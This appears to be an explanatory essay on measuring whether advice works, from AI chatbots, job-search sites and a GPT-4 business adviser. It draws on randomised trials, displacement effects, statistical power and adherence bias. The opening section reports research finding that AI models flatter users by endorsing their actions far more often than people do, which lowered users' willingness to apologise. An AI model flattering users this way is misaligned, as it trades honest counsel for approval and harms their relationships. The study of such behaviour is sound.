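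Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. Neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. They trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but sycophancy swayed them about as much either way.

Participants' messages to the other person in the conflict support these results. Of those who had received the non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic advice. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although the analysis was exploratory. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be why they made people less willing to apologise.

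The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group. (Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as agreement.) The 0.49-point gap could therefore mean that flattery made people less willing to make amends, that criticism made them more willing, or both.

Intending to apologise also doesn't show that a relationship was repaired. People don't always make the apologies they intend to, and the other person may reject an apology or forgive them without one. The researchers heard only one side of each real conflict. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them a greater willingness to apologise wouldn't necessarily have been an improvement. To measure the effect on relationships, researchers could randomly assign the style of advice to people in current conflicts and ask both sides some months later how the relationship is.

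Participants in the live chat rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In a separate test, 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and others that are now fairly old, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

Asking users about their relationships a month later wouldn't necessarily show that flattering advice had harmed them. Suppose, as in the invented example, that people whose relationships score 50 when they ask for advice would average 58 the next month without it, and that flattery lowers that average by 3 points. They will average 55, so many will truthfully report that things have improved since they talked to the assistant. If a more critical version instead raises the average by 2 points, its users will average 60. A randomised comparison of the two versions would show the 5-point difference, but not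 that the flattering version was doing harm.

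## Job-search advice, offered at random but used by choice

In the chatbot experiments on relationships, participants read the advice as part of the study. Elsewhere, people can ignore advice, and those who use it may differ from those who don't. Researchers can still offer it at random. A trial of Bob Emploi, a French website that advises unemployed people on finding work, shows how much researchers can learn this way.

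### A large trial with no effect on employment

The non-profit Bayes Impact launched Bob Emploi, a job-search advice site, in November 2016, using data from Pôle emploi, as France's public employment agency was then called. Bayes Impact's chief executive said the site could lower unemployment by up to 10%. Users entered details such as their education, the job they wanted, and how many applications and interviews they had done so far. The site scored their chances of finding work and suggested what to do next. For example, it might advise someone with many applications but few interviews to rewrite their CV. It also offered step-by-step plans and sent encouraging emails, but it didn't list vacancies.

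Bayes Impact first hoped to learn from the agency's records what helps people find jobs. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* that the records contained too little information about how people searched and what kind of job they found. The advice came instead from interviews with recruiters, caseworkers and career coaches.

In spring 2017, the researchers selected 212,277 people at 254 local job centres who had been registered as unemployed for a year or less. They encouraged a randomly chosen 56.3% of them to use the site, by inviting them to a 90-minute session about it at their job centre and sending them three emails urging them to open an account. The others got neither, but anyone in France could use the site.

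The researchers counted people as users if they opened an account or attended a session. By that definition, 27.2% of the encouraged group used Bob Emploi, compared with 0.2% of the others. The agency's records showed who found work over the next 18 months, and 22.3% of the sample also answered an online survey about their search.

| Result | Without encouragement | Effect of encouragement |
|---|---|---|
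| Used personal contacts to look for work | 62.3% | +1.7 points |
| Followed up with firms after applying | 42.1% | +1.0 point |
| Met a caseworker within six months | 57.2% | +2.4 points |
| Felt supported in the search (0 to 10) | 3.83 | +0.05 |
| Felt motivated in the search (0 to 10) | 6.96 | −0.05 |
| Weekly hours spent looking | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Had any job within 18 months | 59.1% | +0.02 points |
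| Had a job lasting over six months | 25.6% | +0.09 points |
| Days unemployed | 419 | −0.4 |

The last four effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero. People searched slightly differently, but they didn't search for longer or apply for a wider range of jobs. The small rise in feeling supported is borderline significant, and people also felt slightly less motivated. The site's estimate of people's chances didn't make them more realistic either. About 69% of the comparison group took longer to find work than they had expected, and the share was similar in the encouraged group.

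The latest version of the paper, *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2026), also finds that the site did not improve any employment outcome. The researchers suggest that such sites may need to recommend specific vacancies as well as coach people.

Users' own accounts give a different impression. Bayes Impact's *Reduce time to find a job with digital coaching* advertises that job seekers call Bob's coaching "a key factor" in their return to work. Those people may well believe it. But 59.1% of the people without encouragement also found some work within 18 months, and hardly any of them had used Bob. If a similar share of users find work, many will remember a tip from Bob that they followed shortly before. (The page is undated, and the coaching it advertises may be better than what the site offered in 2017.)

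### From the offer to the people who used it

The 0.02-point figure is the effect of the offer, the difference between everyone who was encouraged to use Bob and everyone who wasn't. It is the right figure for an employment agency deciding whether to send such invitations. But nearly three-quarters of the encouraged group never used Bob, so the effect of the offer could be small even if Bob helped its users a lot.

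Suppose that using Bob raises a person's chance of finding work by 5 percentage points, and that researchers encourage 10,000 people to use it and leave another 10,000 alone. At the trial's take-up rates, 2,720 people in the first group and 20 in the second use Bob. The 2,700 extra users find 135 extra jobs (5% of 2,700), which is 1.35 percentage points when averaged over all 10,000 encouraged people. Dividing 1.35 by 0.27, the difference in take-up, gives back the 5 points.

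This works because encouragement can only matter for people whose behaviour it changes. Some people would never use Bob, and a few would use it with or without an invitation. Both kinds are equally common in the two groups, on average, and the invitation makes no difference to their results, so they cancel out of the comparison. What remains comes from people who use Bob only because of the encouragement:

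effect of the offer = difference in take-up × average effect on people who used Bob because of the encouragement.

Dividing both sides by the difference in take-up gives the effect on those people. In the trial, this is 0.022 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.08 points. Statisticians call this kind of study an encouragement design. The random encouragement is an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects outcomes only by changing whether people use the advice.

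The division also increases the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the effect of the offer goes up to 0.4 points, so the upper limit for users is about 1.6 points (0.4 ÷ 0.27, using unrounded figures). Bob could have raised its users' chance of finding work from, say, 59% to a little over 60%, but a much larger benefit is unlikely. By the same calculation, Bob is unlikely to have shortened their unemployment by much more than a week on average.

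The people who used Bob already differed from those who ignored the invitation, so comparing the two groups would not by itself show whether Bob helped. Ben Dhia and colleagues report that 45.6% of users were aged 40 or over, compared with 27.0% of non-users. Users were also more likely to be women, to have a degree and to have been out of work for more than six months.

The survey suggests how misleading that comparison could be. People who answered it differed from the rest of the sample in much the same ways, and were also more likely to use Bob. Among people who were not encouraged to use Bob, almost none of whom did, those who answered the survey spent 471 days unemployed on average, compared with 419 for that whole group. Yet 62.1% of them found some work, compared with 59.1% of the whole group. If Bob's users differed from other people in the same way, a website with no effect would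 appear both to help people find jobs and to keep them unemployed for seven weeks longer.

### What the calculation assumes

The estimate for users depends on three assumptions. The first is that the encouragement was random. Ben Dhia and colleagues compared the two groups on 12 characteristics and found one borderline difference, about what chance would produce. The survey results are slightly less reliable because people in the encouraged group were a little less likely to answer.

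It is harder to be sure that the encouragement affected people only by getting them to use Bob. The sessions began by covering the value of personal and professional contacts, and caseworkers also presented Emploi Store, the agency's collection of online services. Someone could have learned something useful there without ever opening a Bob account, so the researchers counted attending a session as use.

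That choice makes the assumption more believable but changes what the estimate means. Only 13.2% of the encouraged group opened an account that the researchers could identify. So about half of the "users" had attended a session without opening such an account, and the 1.5-point limit applies to a mixture of the website and the session. If we count only people with accounts, the difference in take-up falls to 13 points and the limit rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.13, or about 3 points. But this calculation assumes the sessions had no effect on people who attended and never opened an account.

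The researchers measured how much the sessions had promoted other services. Among survey respondents, encouragement raised reported use of Bob by 26.9 points and of Emploi Store by only 4.6. They conclude that the results mostly reflect Bob. This seems reasonable for employment, since the two effects would cancel out only if the sessions helped people find work and Bob did equal harm. It is less convincing for the changes in how people searched. The 1.7-point rise in the use of personal contacts could easily have come from caseworkers recommending this method in person, and the sessions may also partly explain the extra meetings with caseworkers.

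The third assumption is that the encouragement didn't put anyone off using Bob. Someone who would have found Bob on their own might have avoided it once the job centre started sending emails about it. If only 0.2% of people use Bob without encouragement, at most about 0.2% can be put off in this way, too few to matter much. The true share may be higher, because some people may have opened accounts with an email address that the researchers couldn't match. When the researchers also counted people who said in the survey that they used Bob, the share of users in the comparison group was 16.3%. But the difference in take-up among survey respondents, which the calculation divides by, hardly changed, going from 41.4 to 45.3 points.

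Even if all three assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to people who used Bob because of the encouragement, not to those who ignored three emails or the few who would have found the site by themselves. Similarly, a developer who randomly sends reminders to use an AI assistant will learn how it affects people who needed a reminder. Most people who ask an assistant for advice do so without one, and they may benefit more or less.

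### The same recommendation, with and without a push

Bob combined information, planning and encouragement, so the trial can't show whether any one of them would have worked better alone. A trial in Kenya is testing this directly but has no results yet. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) describes the plan, which covers about 4,000 young job seekers.

A quarter of the participants get no extra guidance, a quarter talk to a human mentor, a quarter use an AI tool called Compass, and the rest get both Compass and a mentor. Compass asks people about their skills and preferences and recommends jobs and careers. Half of the people with Compass, chosen at random, receive only its recommendation. The other half also have a second conversation with the AI, which encourages them and helps them plan how to act on the recommendation.

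A human adviser would find it hard to give two people the same recommendation and then encourage only one of them, because enthusiasm tends to affect the recommendation itself. An AI tool can keep the recommendation separate from the encouragement. The mentors don't know which of their job seekers have the second conversation, so they can't adjust their own advice to it. The encouragement is therefore random, unlike the feeling of accountability in the trial of the career coach Leon.

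The conversation could get people to do more without leaving them better off. Baier therefore looks at whether people apply for the recommended kind of work and, six to nine months later, whether they are employed, what they earn and how well their job suits them. To measure how well the job suits them, Baier asks people before the trial what they care about in a job and later scores their job by those preferences. If the guidance works by informing people, they should end up in jobs that suit them and stay there, but if it works by persuading them, they may apply for more jobs at first and later regret their choice and leave.

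The trial will probably detect an effect of the conversation only if the effect is at least about 0.12 standard deviations. That is small by the standards of the trials described so far, but a real effect could be even smaller.

### Predicting results four years ahead

Because six to nine months is a short part of a career, Baier also wants to know how the guidance affects earnings, job quality and the longest unbroken period of work over four years. To avoid waiting that long, Baier plans to predict these results with a surrogate index, a score that combines several early results into a forecast of a later one.

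To build one, researchers need a separate set of people whose early and later results are both on record. For this trial they come from the Kenya Life Panel Survey, which follows people over many years. Let h(s) be the average long-run result of people in the survey whose early results were s. The researchers then calculate h for each person in the trial from that person's early results. The predicted long-run effect of the guidance is

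average of h among people offered guidance − average of h among people not offered it.

Suppose that in the survey, 70% of people with a job after nine months also have one after four years, compared with 40% of people without a job after nine months. In the trial, guidance raises employment after nine months from 40% to 50%. The forecast employment rate after four years is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52% without guidance and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% with it, so the index predicts that guidance will raise employment after four years by 3 percentage points.

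This prediction will be wrong if the guidance affects later results in ways the early ones don't capture. An encouraging conversation might push people into jobs they soon leave, in which case the true effect could be zero. Or the guidance might lead someone to start a two-year course. That person would have no job after nine months and count as a failure, although the course might later double their pay.

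The survey pattern may also reflect what kind of person finds work early. If ambitious people are more likely to have a job both after nine months and after four years, part of the 30-point gap comes from ambition. Guidance that gets someone a job won't make them ambitious, so the prediction would then be too high. This is the same confounding problem as in the pay example. Randomising the guidance doesn't remove it, because nobody randomised who found early jobs in the survey. The prediction can also be wrong if the people in the survey had different prospects from the people in the trial, or if the job market has changed since.

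Using several early measures reduces these risks. For instance, someone who hates their new job might count as a success on employment but score badly on how well the job suits them.

Other trials show that early gains can disappear. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) tested job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in France. After eight months, the people assigned to it were more likely to have found a stable job, but the advantage was temporary. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) tested automated recommendations of other occupations in Denmark. On a simple comparison, these raised earnings by 2.4% over the first six months, but there was no clear difference over the full year. In both cases, an index built on results at six to eight months could have wrongly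 predicted lasting benefits. With Bob, people made more use of their contacts but were no more likely to find work, so even earlier signs can also mislead.

### Jobs that someone else would have had

A job that goes to one person is unavailable to everyone else, so the French and Danish researchers both wanted to know whether people who got help were finding jobs at the expense of other job seekers. Economists call this displacement. It is a form of interference, the same problem that made it hard to credit advice with a couple's reconciliation.

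Suppose a town has 1,000 job seekers and 400 jobs, and everyone has a 40% chance of getting one. A researcher randomly picks 500 people and gives them excellent interview advice. Of these, 225 get a job (45%), as do 175 of the others (35%). The researcher reports that the advice raises the chance of getting a job by 10 points. But 400 people would have found jobs without the advice too. The advice raised the first group's chance by 5 points and lowered the second group's by 5, and the 10-point difference combines both effects.

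The advice made the comparison group worse off, so that group no longer shows what would have happened without the advice, even though randomisation worked perfectly. The researcher needs to compare this town with a similar one where nobody gets the advice, because a larger trial in the same town would have the same problem.

The French experiment was designed to provide this. According to the published version, *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013), the researchers first randomly set the share of job seekers to assign to the programme in each of 235 local labour markets at none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose which job seekers to assign within each market.

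The design produced two kinds of comparison group, which Crépon calls "exposed" and "pure" in *Inform, Reveal and Innovate*. People in the exposed group got no extra help but were looking for work alongside people who did, while people in the pure group lived in places where nobody got it. In the invented town, the exposed group has a 35% chance of a job and a pure group elsewhere would have 40%, so the advice lowered the chances of people who didn't get it by 5 percentage points.

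Crépon and colleagues found that the programme's gains came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who didn't benefit from it, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial that compared only people in the same town would have missed this.

A more recent evaluation, which wasn't randomised, supports the same conclusion. IPP's *Évaluation quantitative de l’accompagnement rénové des bénéficiaires du RSA* (2026) examines 18 areas of France where people on the RSA, a minimum-income benefit, got more frequent meetings with counsellors. Over the following year, participants were about 3.2 percentage points more likely to have a job than similar people elsewhere. Some of that difference may be selection bias, because counsellors could approach the most promising people first. Among everyone on the RSA in those areas, including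 non-participants, the gain after six months was about 0.9 points. People on the RSA nearby, who were competing for the same jobs but couldn't join, became less likely to find work, and IPP can't rule out a net effect of zero.

Subsidised jobs explain some of this. They accounted for nearly two-thirds of the participants' gain in lasting employment. The government pays for them out of a fixed annual budget, so a counsellor who finds one for a participant may be taking it from someone else.

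### When software writes the application

Displacement may also matter for AI help with applications. In April 2023, the freelance platform Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that writes a cover letter for each job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5 million cover letters from before and after the launch. Access wasn't random, so they compared how results changed for workers who got the tool and for workers who didn't.

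They estimate that access raised the chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by 0.43 percentage points. For applications written with the tool, the estimated increase is 3.56 points, which is large compared with the earlier average of 7.02%. As in the Bob trial, the effect on users is much larger than the effect of access because most applications didn't use the tool. The evidence for both figures is fairly weak (significant at the 10% level but not at 5%), and the effect tapered off after two months.

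Even if the 0.43-point difference is accurate, it may be a poor measure of the benefit to workers as a whole. Suppose the tool changed who got callbacks but not the total number. Because workers with access sent 84.9% of the applications, they would gain only about 0.07 points, while the others would lose about 0.36. Most of the 0.43-point difference would then be harm to people without the tool.

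Some of Cui and colleagues' results fit this, though they don't show that it happened. In their simulations, workers without the tool become less likely to be hired. In the real data, they found no change in the overall number of interviews or hires, but they call that finding preliminary. After the launch, a cover letter closely matched to the job became a much weaker predictor of a callback, probably because employers could no longer tell much from it. Employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews, which could make it harder for newcomers to get started.

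### Too many people with the same advice

In the Danish trial, the people who lost out were mainly others who had received the advice. Altmann and colleagues studied 92,098 people on unemployment benefit, who had to log in to a government website every week. Some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, some saw suggestions for related occupations, and some saw both. The comparison group saw only general information about the site. The researchers gave advice to no one in 10 municipalities, to 60% of people in another 44, and to 90% in the remaining 44.

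A simple comparison of people with and without advice showed little benefit. Over a year, the vacancy information raised earnings by about 2%, and the other two versions had no clear effect. But where fewer than half of the local job seekers got advice, either kind of information alone raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5%. Where more than three-quarters got it, recipients did no better than the comparison group. People without advice didn't lose out and may have gained a little.

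The applications suggest this happened because, where most people got advice, those with similar profiles saw similar suggestions and competed for the same vacancies, which left less competition for other jobs. A small trial would have correctly shown that the advice worked well for its participants, but it would have been a poor guide to what happens when a whole country gets the advice. The same could be true of a popular AI assistant that gives similar job-search advice to millions of people.

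This may be one reason why smaller trials of job-search advice have looked better than the Bob trial. On VoxEU, the Bob researchers describe a British trial with 300 job seekers, in which automated suggestions of other occupations led to more interviews, and a South African one with 1,100, in which filling in a job-search plan led to more job offers and employment. They suggest that researchers' involvement may have improved the advice in those trials. Less crowding could also have helped, since 300 people are unlikely to compete with each other for the same jobs.

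Crowding is a less likely explanation for Bob's own results, because its users didn't start applying for a wider range of jobs. Displacement of the French kind can't explain them, because if Bob's users had been taking jobs from the comparison group, the site would have looked better in the trial than it was.

Crépon describes a newer French trial designed from the start to account for competition between job seekers. Job seekers in one region get ten recommended vacancies a week, some of them from an AI system that predicts where each person is likely to be hired. The researchers vary the share of people who get the AI system's recommendations across small markets, each made up of one occupation in one local area. By February 2025, the weekly emails had led people to send more applications, but results on hiring were not yet available.

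## Business advice in Kenya: one adviser, different results

In the Danish trial, the value of a job suggestion depended on how many other people got similar ones. A trial in Kenya found that the effect of an AI adviser can also depend on who asks for advice.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and clothes shops, from May to November 2023. They recruited the owners with a Facebook advert that didn't mention AI. A randomly chosen half got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one. The researchers warned this group that some of the advice might be wrong. The other half got links to standard business guides from the International Labour Organization. Hardly anyone in that half mentioned the guides when describing changes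 to their business, so the comparison is probably close to one with no advice.

The researchers surveyed owners about their revenue and profits three times before the adviser's launch and four times afterwards, and combined the two measures into one score. About 88% of the owners with access used the adviser at least once, so the effect of offering it should be close to its effect on users, unlike in the Bob trial.

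Average monthly profits rose by 37% among owners with the adviser, from 19,010 to 25,987 Kenyan shillings. But profits also rose among owners with the guides, by 28%. They started slightly higher and ended at almost the same level, 25,699 shillings.

### Gains for some and losses for others

The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. The researchers then split the owners at the median of their earlier performance, and the two halves had very different results.

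| Group | Estimated effect of the adviser | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | None detectable | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | Over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Difference between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The correction accounts for the greater chance of getting a significant result by luck when researchers run several tests. Even after the correction, there is good evidence that the adviser harmed the weaker owners and that its effect differed between weaker and stronger owners. The evidence that it helped the stronger owners is less strong, although the estimated gain is larger than the estimated loss. Revenue and profits vary much more among successful businesses, which makes the adviser's effect on those businesses harder to measure.

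A 2024 revision by Otis and colleagues gives intervals for slightly different estimates. Converted roughly into percentages, the intervals run from a 13% loss to a 3% loss for the weaker owners, and from a 2% loss to a 30% gain for the stronger ones.

The size of the estimates also changed as the researchers revised their analysis, but the direction stayed the same. In the first draft, Otis and colleagues estimated the stronger owners' gain at just over 20%. The difference between the stronger and weaker halves was 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 revision and is a little over 0.20 in the published version.

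Otis and colleagues registered this split before the follow-up surveys, which makes it less likely that they found a group that seemed to lose only by trying many ways of dividing people. They also registered splits by gender and earlier use of ChatGPT, neither of which showed a clear difference. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because it would affect owners with and without the adviser equally.

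Owners reported their own revenue and profits, so enthusiasm for the adviser could account for some of the stronger owners' gain. A new tool seems unlikely to have made the weaker owners report lower profits unless they really were doing worse. Since the owners were spread across Kenya, they were probably not taking customers from each other, but the stronger ones may still have gained at the expense of competitors outside the trial.

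GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is far less capable than current models. Its only information about the businesses was what owners typed into WhatsApp, and its instructions were fairly short. The sizes of these effects are therefore a poor guide to the effects a current assistant would have.

### Which advice the owners followed

Otis and colleagues found little sign that the weaker owners asked worse questions or got worse answers. Weaker owners sent 18.7 messages on average and stronger ones 15.5, about similar topics. In both halves, the median owner who used the adviser got 15 suggestions. In the 2024 revision, the researchers trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the owner was in the weaker or stronger half. It was right 49% of the time using the questions and 48% using the adviser's answers, no better than chance.

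The researchers argue that stronger and weaker owners differed in which advice they carried out. Among weaker owners with the guides, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business. The adviser raised this share by 11.9 percentage points among weaker owners but had no clear effect among stronger ones. Stronger owners with the adviser used more unusual words, which suggests more specific changes, and were more likely to say they had learned something from the AI. The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, gives examples such as a cybercafe owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

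In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. To measure difficulty, the researchers compared each question with two example questions, one from a business in deep trouble and one from a business with few problems. Weaker owners' questions were closer to the first, but only by 0.22 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.10. When the researchers later examined the questions and answers more broadly, they found no clear difference between the halves, but they did find one in what owners said they had changed. Their explanation changed because they analysed the text from the same trial differently.

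The newer explanation has better support, but it is still much less certain than the trial result. The researchers first ran their planned tests of seven possible explanations, using survey questions on subjects such as management practices and use of time, and found no consistent pattern. They analyzed the text afterwards.

The trial assigned the adviser at random, so the adviser probably caused the extra mentions of discounts and advertising. But the trial didn't randomly assign owners to cut prices or buy adverts, so it can't show that doing so lowered their profits. The adviser may have hurt some businesses in another way, such as by encouraging a costly new product, and the owners may have cut prices in response.

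Discounts and advertising also seem unlikely to explain the whole loss. Stronger owners without the adviser mentioned them slightly more often (55%) than weaker owners with it (53%), so they can't be bad for every business. And if only 11.9% of the weaker owners made these changes because of the adviser, the same division as in the Bob trial shows that each would have to have done about 80% worse, on average, to produce a loss of nearly 10% across the whole group. The true drop could be smaller, because the researchers counted discounts roughly, by searching for words such as "free" and "offer", and because owners who would have cut prices anyway may have cut them further.

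A developer could test the explanation by leaving discounts and advertising out of the suggestions given to a random subset of weaker owners. If the explanation is right, those owners should do better than the rest. Owners could also get help choosing which suggestions to follow. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help with this.

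### What a score for advice would measure

In the invented pay example, the advice helped everyone equally, but comparing the wrong people made it look better than it was. The Kenyan results raise a different problem, which remains even in a perfect randomised trial. Similar answers from the same adviser can help some businesses and harm others. A developer who tested this adviser only on strong businesses might conclude that it works, while one who tested it only on weak businesses would conclude that it does harm, and both could be right about the people they studied.

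The results also depend on what people do with an answer. One milk seller from the weaker half asked what else to sell. The adviser suggested tea and coffee, cereal, bread, sweeteners, and other dairy products. The seller chose dairy products, struggled to find a reliable supplier, and later reported that yogurt hadn't worked. Another shopkeeper might have chosen tea from the same list and done well. A developer who scored the answer by the seller's profits would give the four suggestions the seller apparently never tried the same low score as dairy products.

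The adviser can still be partly responsible for a bad choice. If people who get five suggestions often pick one that doesn't suit them, the adviser could offer fewer, or first ask whether the seller has a supplier and a fridge. A developer can only find out whether either change helps by comparing versions of the adviser among the people who tend to choose badly.

An average can also hide harm to poorer users. Suppose half of an adviser's users make $100 a month in profit and half make $300. The advice lowers the poorer users' profits by 10%, or $10 each, and raises the richer users' profits by 15%, or $45 each, so average profits rise by $17.50. An adviser that raised everyone's profits by 5% would add only $10 on average. A developer who chose between them by average profit would pick the first, even though it makes half its users poorer.

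To see this, the developer has to report results separately for each group, and should define the groups by something measured before the advice. If it sorted users by their profits afterwards, some would count as strong performers only because the advice had worked.

Starting performance doesn't capture every difference between owners. In the 2024 revision, Otis and colleagues also used a machine-learning method to sort owners by how much the adviser was likely to help them. The adviser lowered performance by an estimated 0.27 standard deviations in the half predicted to benefit less and raised it by 0.35 in the other half. Stronger owners were more common in the second half, but both halves included stronger and weaker owners.

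### How many people a trial needs

The average effect may not have been zero, even though the trial didn't detect one. In the 2024 revision, the estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. According to the February 2024 draft, the estimate is equivalent to a 3.2–4.4% rise in profits and revenue, and the trial was too small to detect an effect of that size. Given the width of the interval, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take around 6,000 owners.

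The chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is called its statistical power. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a result that either happens or doesn't, such as getting a raise, suppose the rate is p₁ without the advice and p₂ with it, and that there are n people in each group. The standard error, which measures how far the observed difference typically strays from the true one by chance, is

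√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n).

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

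n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Suppose advice raises the chance of a raise from 50% to 52%. The first term is about 7.85, the square brackets come to 0.25 + 0.2496 = 0.4996, and the last term is 0.02² = 0.0004. So n is about 9,800 people in each group, or 19,600 altogether. The number falls quickly as the effect gets larger, because the formula divides by its square:

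| Chance of a raise with the advice (50% without it) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 51% | 39,200 |
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 60% | 385 |

Most advice that is useful probably has a small effect on something as complicated as pay, so trials with a few hundred people will often miss it. An AI developer with millions of users can run a much larger trial if it can find out what happened to those users.

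Learning whether advice works better for one group than another takes even more people. If half the users are in a strong position and half in a weak one, each half gives a noisier estimate than the whole, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their noise. The standard error doubles, so a trial needs about four times as many people. Detecting a 2-point difference between the halves would take about 39,200 people in each arm. Otis and colleagues could detect a difference with 640 owners because it was large.

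Measuring people before the advice can reduce the number of people a trial needs. Suppose one shop usually earns 10,000 shillings a month and another earns 50,000. Most of the difference between their later earnings is unrelated to the advice, and researchers can subtract the part that the earlier earnings predict. If the correlation between earlier and later results is r, the remaining variance is 1 − r² of the original. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 0.51, so the trial needs only about half as many people. Averaging several surveys also helps, because one unusually good or bad week then matters less. The Kenyan researchers therefore ran three surveys beforehand and four afterwards.

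A trial of pay advice would probably gain less from this. Last month's profits are a good guide to next month's, but someone's salary and job title are a much weaker guide to whether their boss will agree to a raise.

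## A diet that worked and the people who kept to it

The Kenyan shopkeepers chose which suggestions to follow, so the trial couldn't show what any single suggestion did. Diet plans raise the same problem. Suppose an assistant gives thousands of users the same plan, and those who keep to it lose far more weight than those who give up. That difference doesn't establish that the plan works when followed, because the users weren't randomly assigned to keep to it or give up.

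*Weight loss and lifestyle change among high-risk individuals* (LaPointe and Merrill, 2023) studied 5,516 people in New York State who had enrolled in Brook+, a year-long digital programme for preventing diabetes. After adjusting for age and gender, it linked completing the programme to losing 5% of one's weight. But people who complete a year-long programme may have more time to cook, better health or more determination than those who drop out, and might have lost more weight even without it.

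Adherence is how closely a person follows an adviser's recommendations. Adherence bias is how much the outcomes of people who follow advice would differ from those of people who don't if the advice had no effect.

### Pills with no active ingredient

The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that began in 1966, shows how large this bias can be. Researchers randomly assigned 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack to one of five treatments or a placebo. The men were supposed to take up to nine pills a day, and every four months clinic staff asked them how many they had taken or counted the ones they brought back. In 1980, the researchers compared men who had taken at least 80% of their pills with those who had taken fewer.

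| | Good adherers who died within five years | Poor adherers who died within five years | All men in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate, one of the drugs | 15.0% | 24.6% | 20.0% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 20.9% |

The overall death rates, which don't depend on who took their pills, show no clear benefit from clofibrate. Men who took the drug properly died less often than men who didn't, but the gap was even larger among men taking a placebo, which can hardly have kept them alive. The first two figures for clofibrate therefore don't show that taking it properly prevents deaths.

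The researchers tried to remove the bias by adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, such as smoking, blood pressure and earlier heart attacks. This only reduced the gap in the placebo group from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. Many statisticians concluded from this that researchers should compare whole groups as randomised and distrust any analysis based on who followed the treatment.

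Other trials found similar patterns. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes a study of women taking a placebo in which poor adherers had twice the rate of hip fractures and 1.67 times the rate of cancer deaths. It also mentions a study linking regular placebo use to better outcomes for road and workplace accidents. In a trial of 7,599 heart-failure patients, good adherers did better whether they took the drug or the placebo, according to HealthDay's *Adherence to Medication Linked to Lower CHF Deaths*.

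The bias could easily be worse for diets. Keeping to a diet is harder than taking pills, and many things that make it easier, such as good sleep and a quiet month at work, may also affect weight directly.

### Using what happened after the start

Before the Coronary Drug Project began, every participant had to take at least 80% of his placebo pills during a two-month test. The men who later became poor adherers had therefore all taken most of their pills at first, which suggests that something changed for many of them. A man might develop heart failure in the third year, stop taking his pills because he felt ill, and then die of heart failure. Adjusting for his health at the start of the trial would not account for an illness that developed later.

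Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalysed the placebo group with methods that didn't exist in 1980. (The official data tapes had become unreadable, but the project's chief statistician had kept a copy.) They used inverse probability weighting, which gives each person a weight of

1 ÷ the probability that someone with the same history would have done what this person did.

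Suppose 200 people start a diet that has no effect. A month later, 100 of them are under stress at work and 100 are not. Of the people without stress, 80% keep to the diet, and half lose weight whether or not they keep to it. Of the people under stress, 20% keep to the diet, and 10% lose weight either way.

| | People | Number who lose weight | Each person counts as | Weighted number of people | Weighted number who lose weight |
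|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to it, no stress | 80 | 40 | 1.25 | 100 | 50 |
| Kept to it, stress | 20 | 2 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Gave up, no stress | 20 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Gave up, stress | 80 | 8 | 1.25 | 100 | 10 |

Before weighting, 42% of the people who kept to the diet lost weight, compared with 18% of those who gave up, so the useless diet appears to add 24 percentage points. But only one in five people under stress kept to it, so each person who did is counted as five (1 ÷ 0.2) to represent the four who gave up as well. After weighting, half the people in each group are under stress, and 60 out of 200, or 30%, lose weight in both groups.

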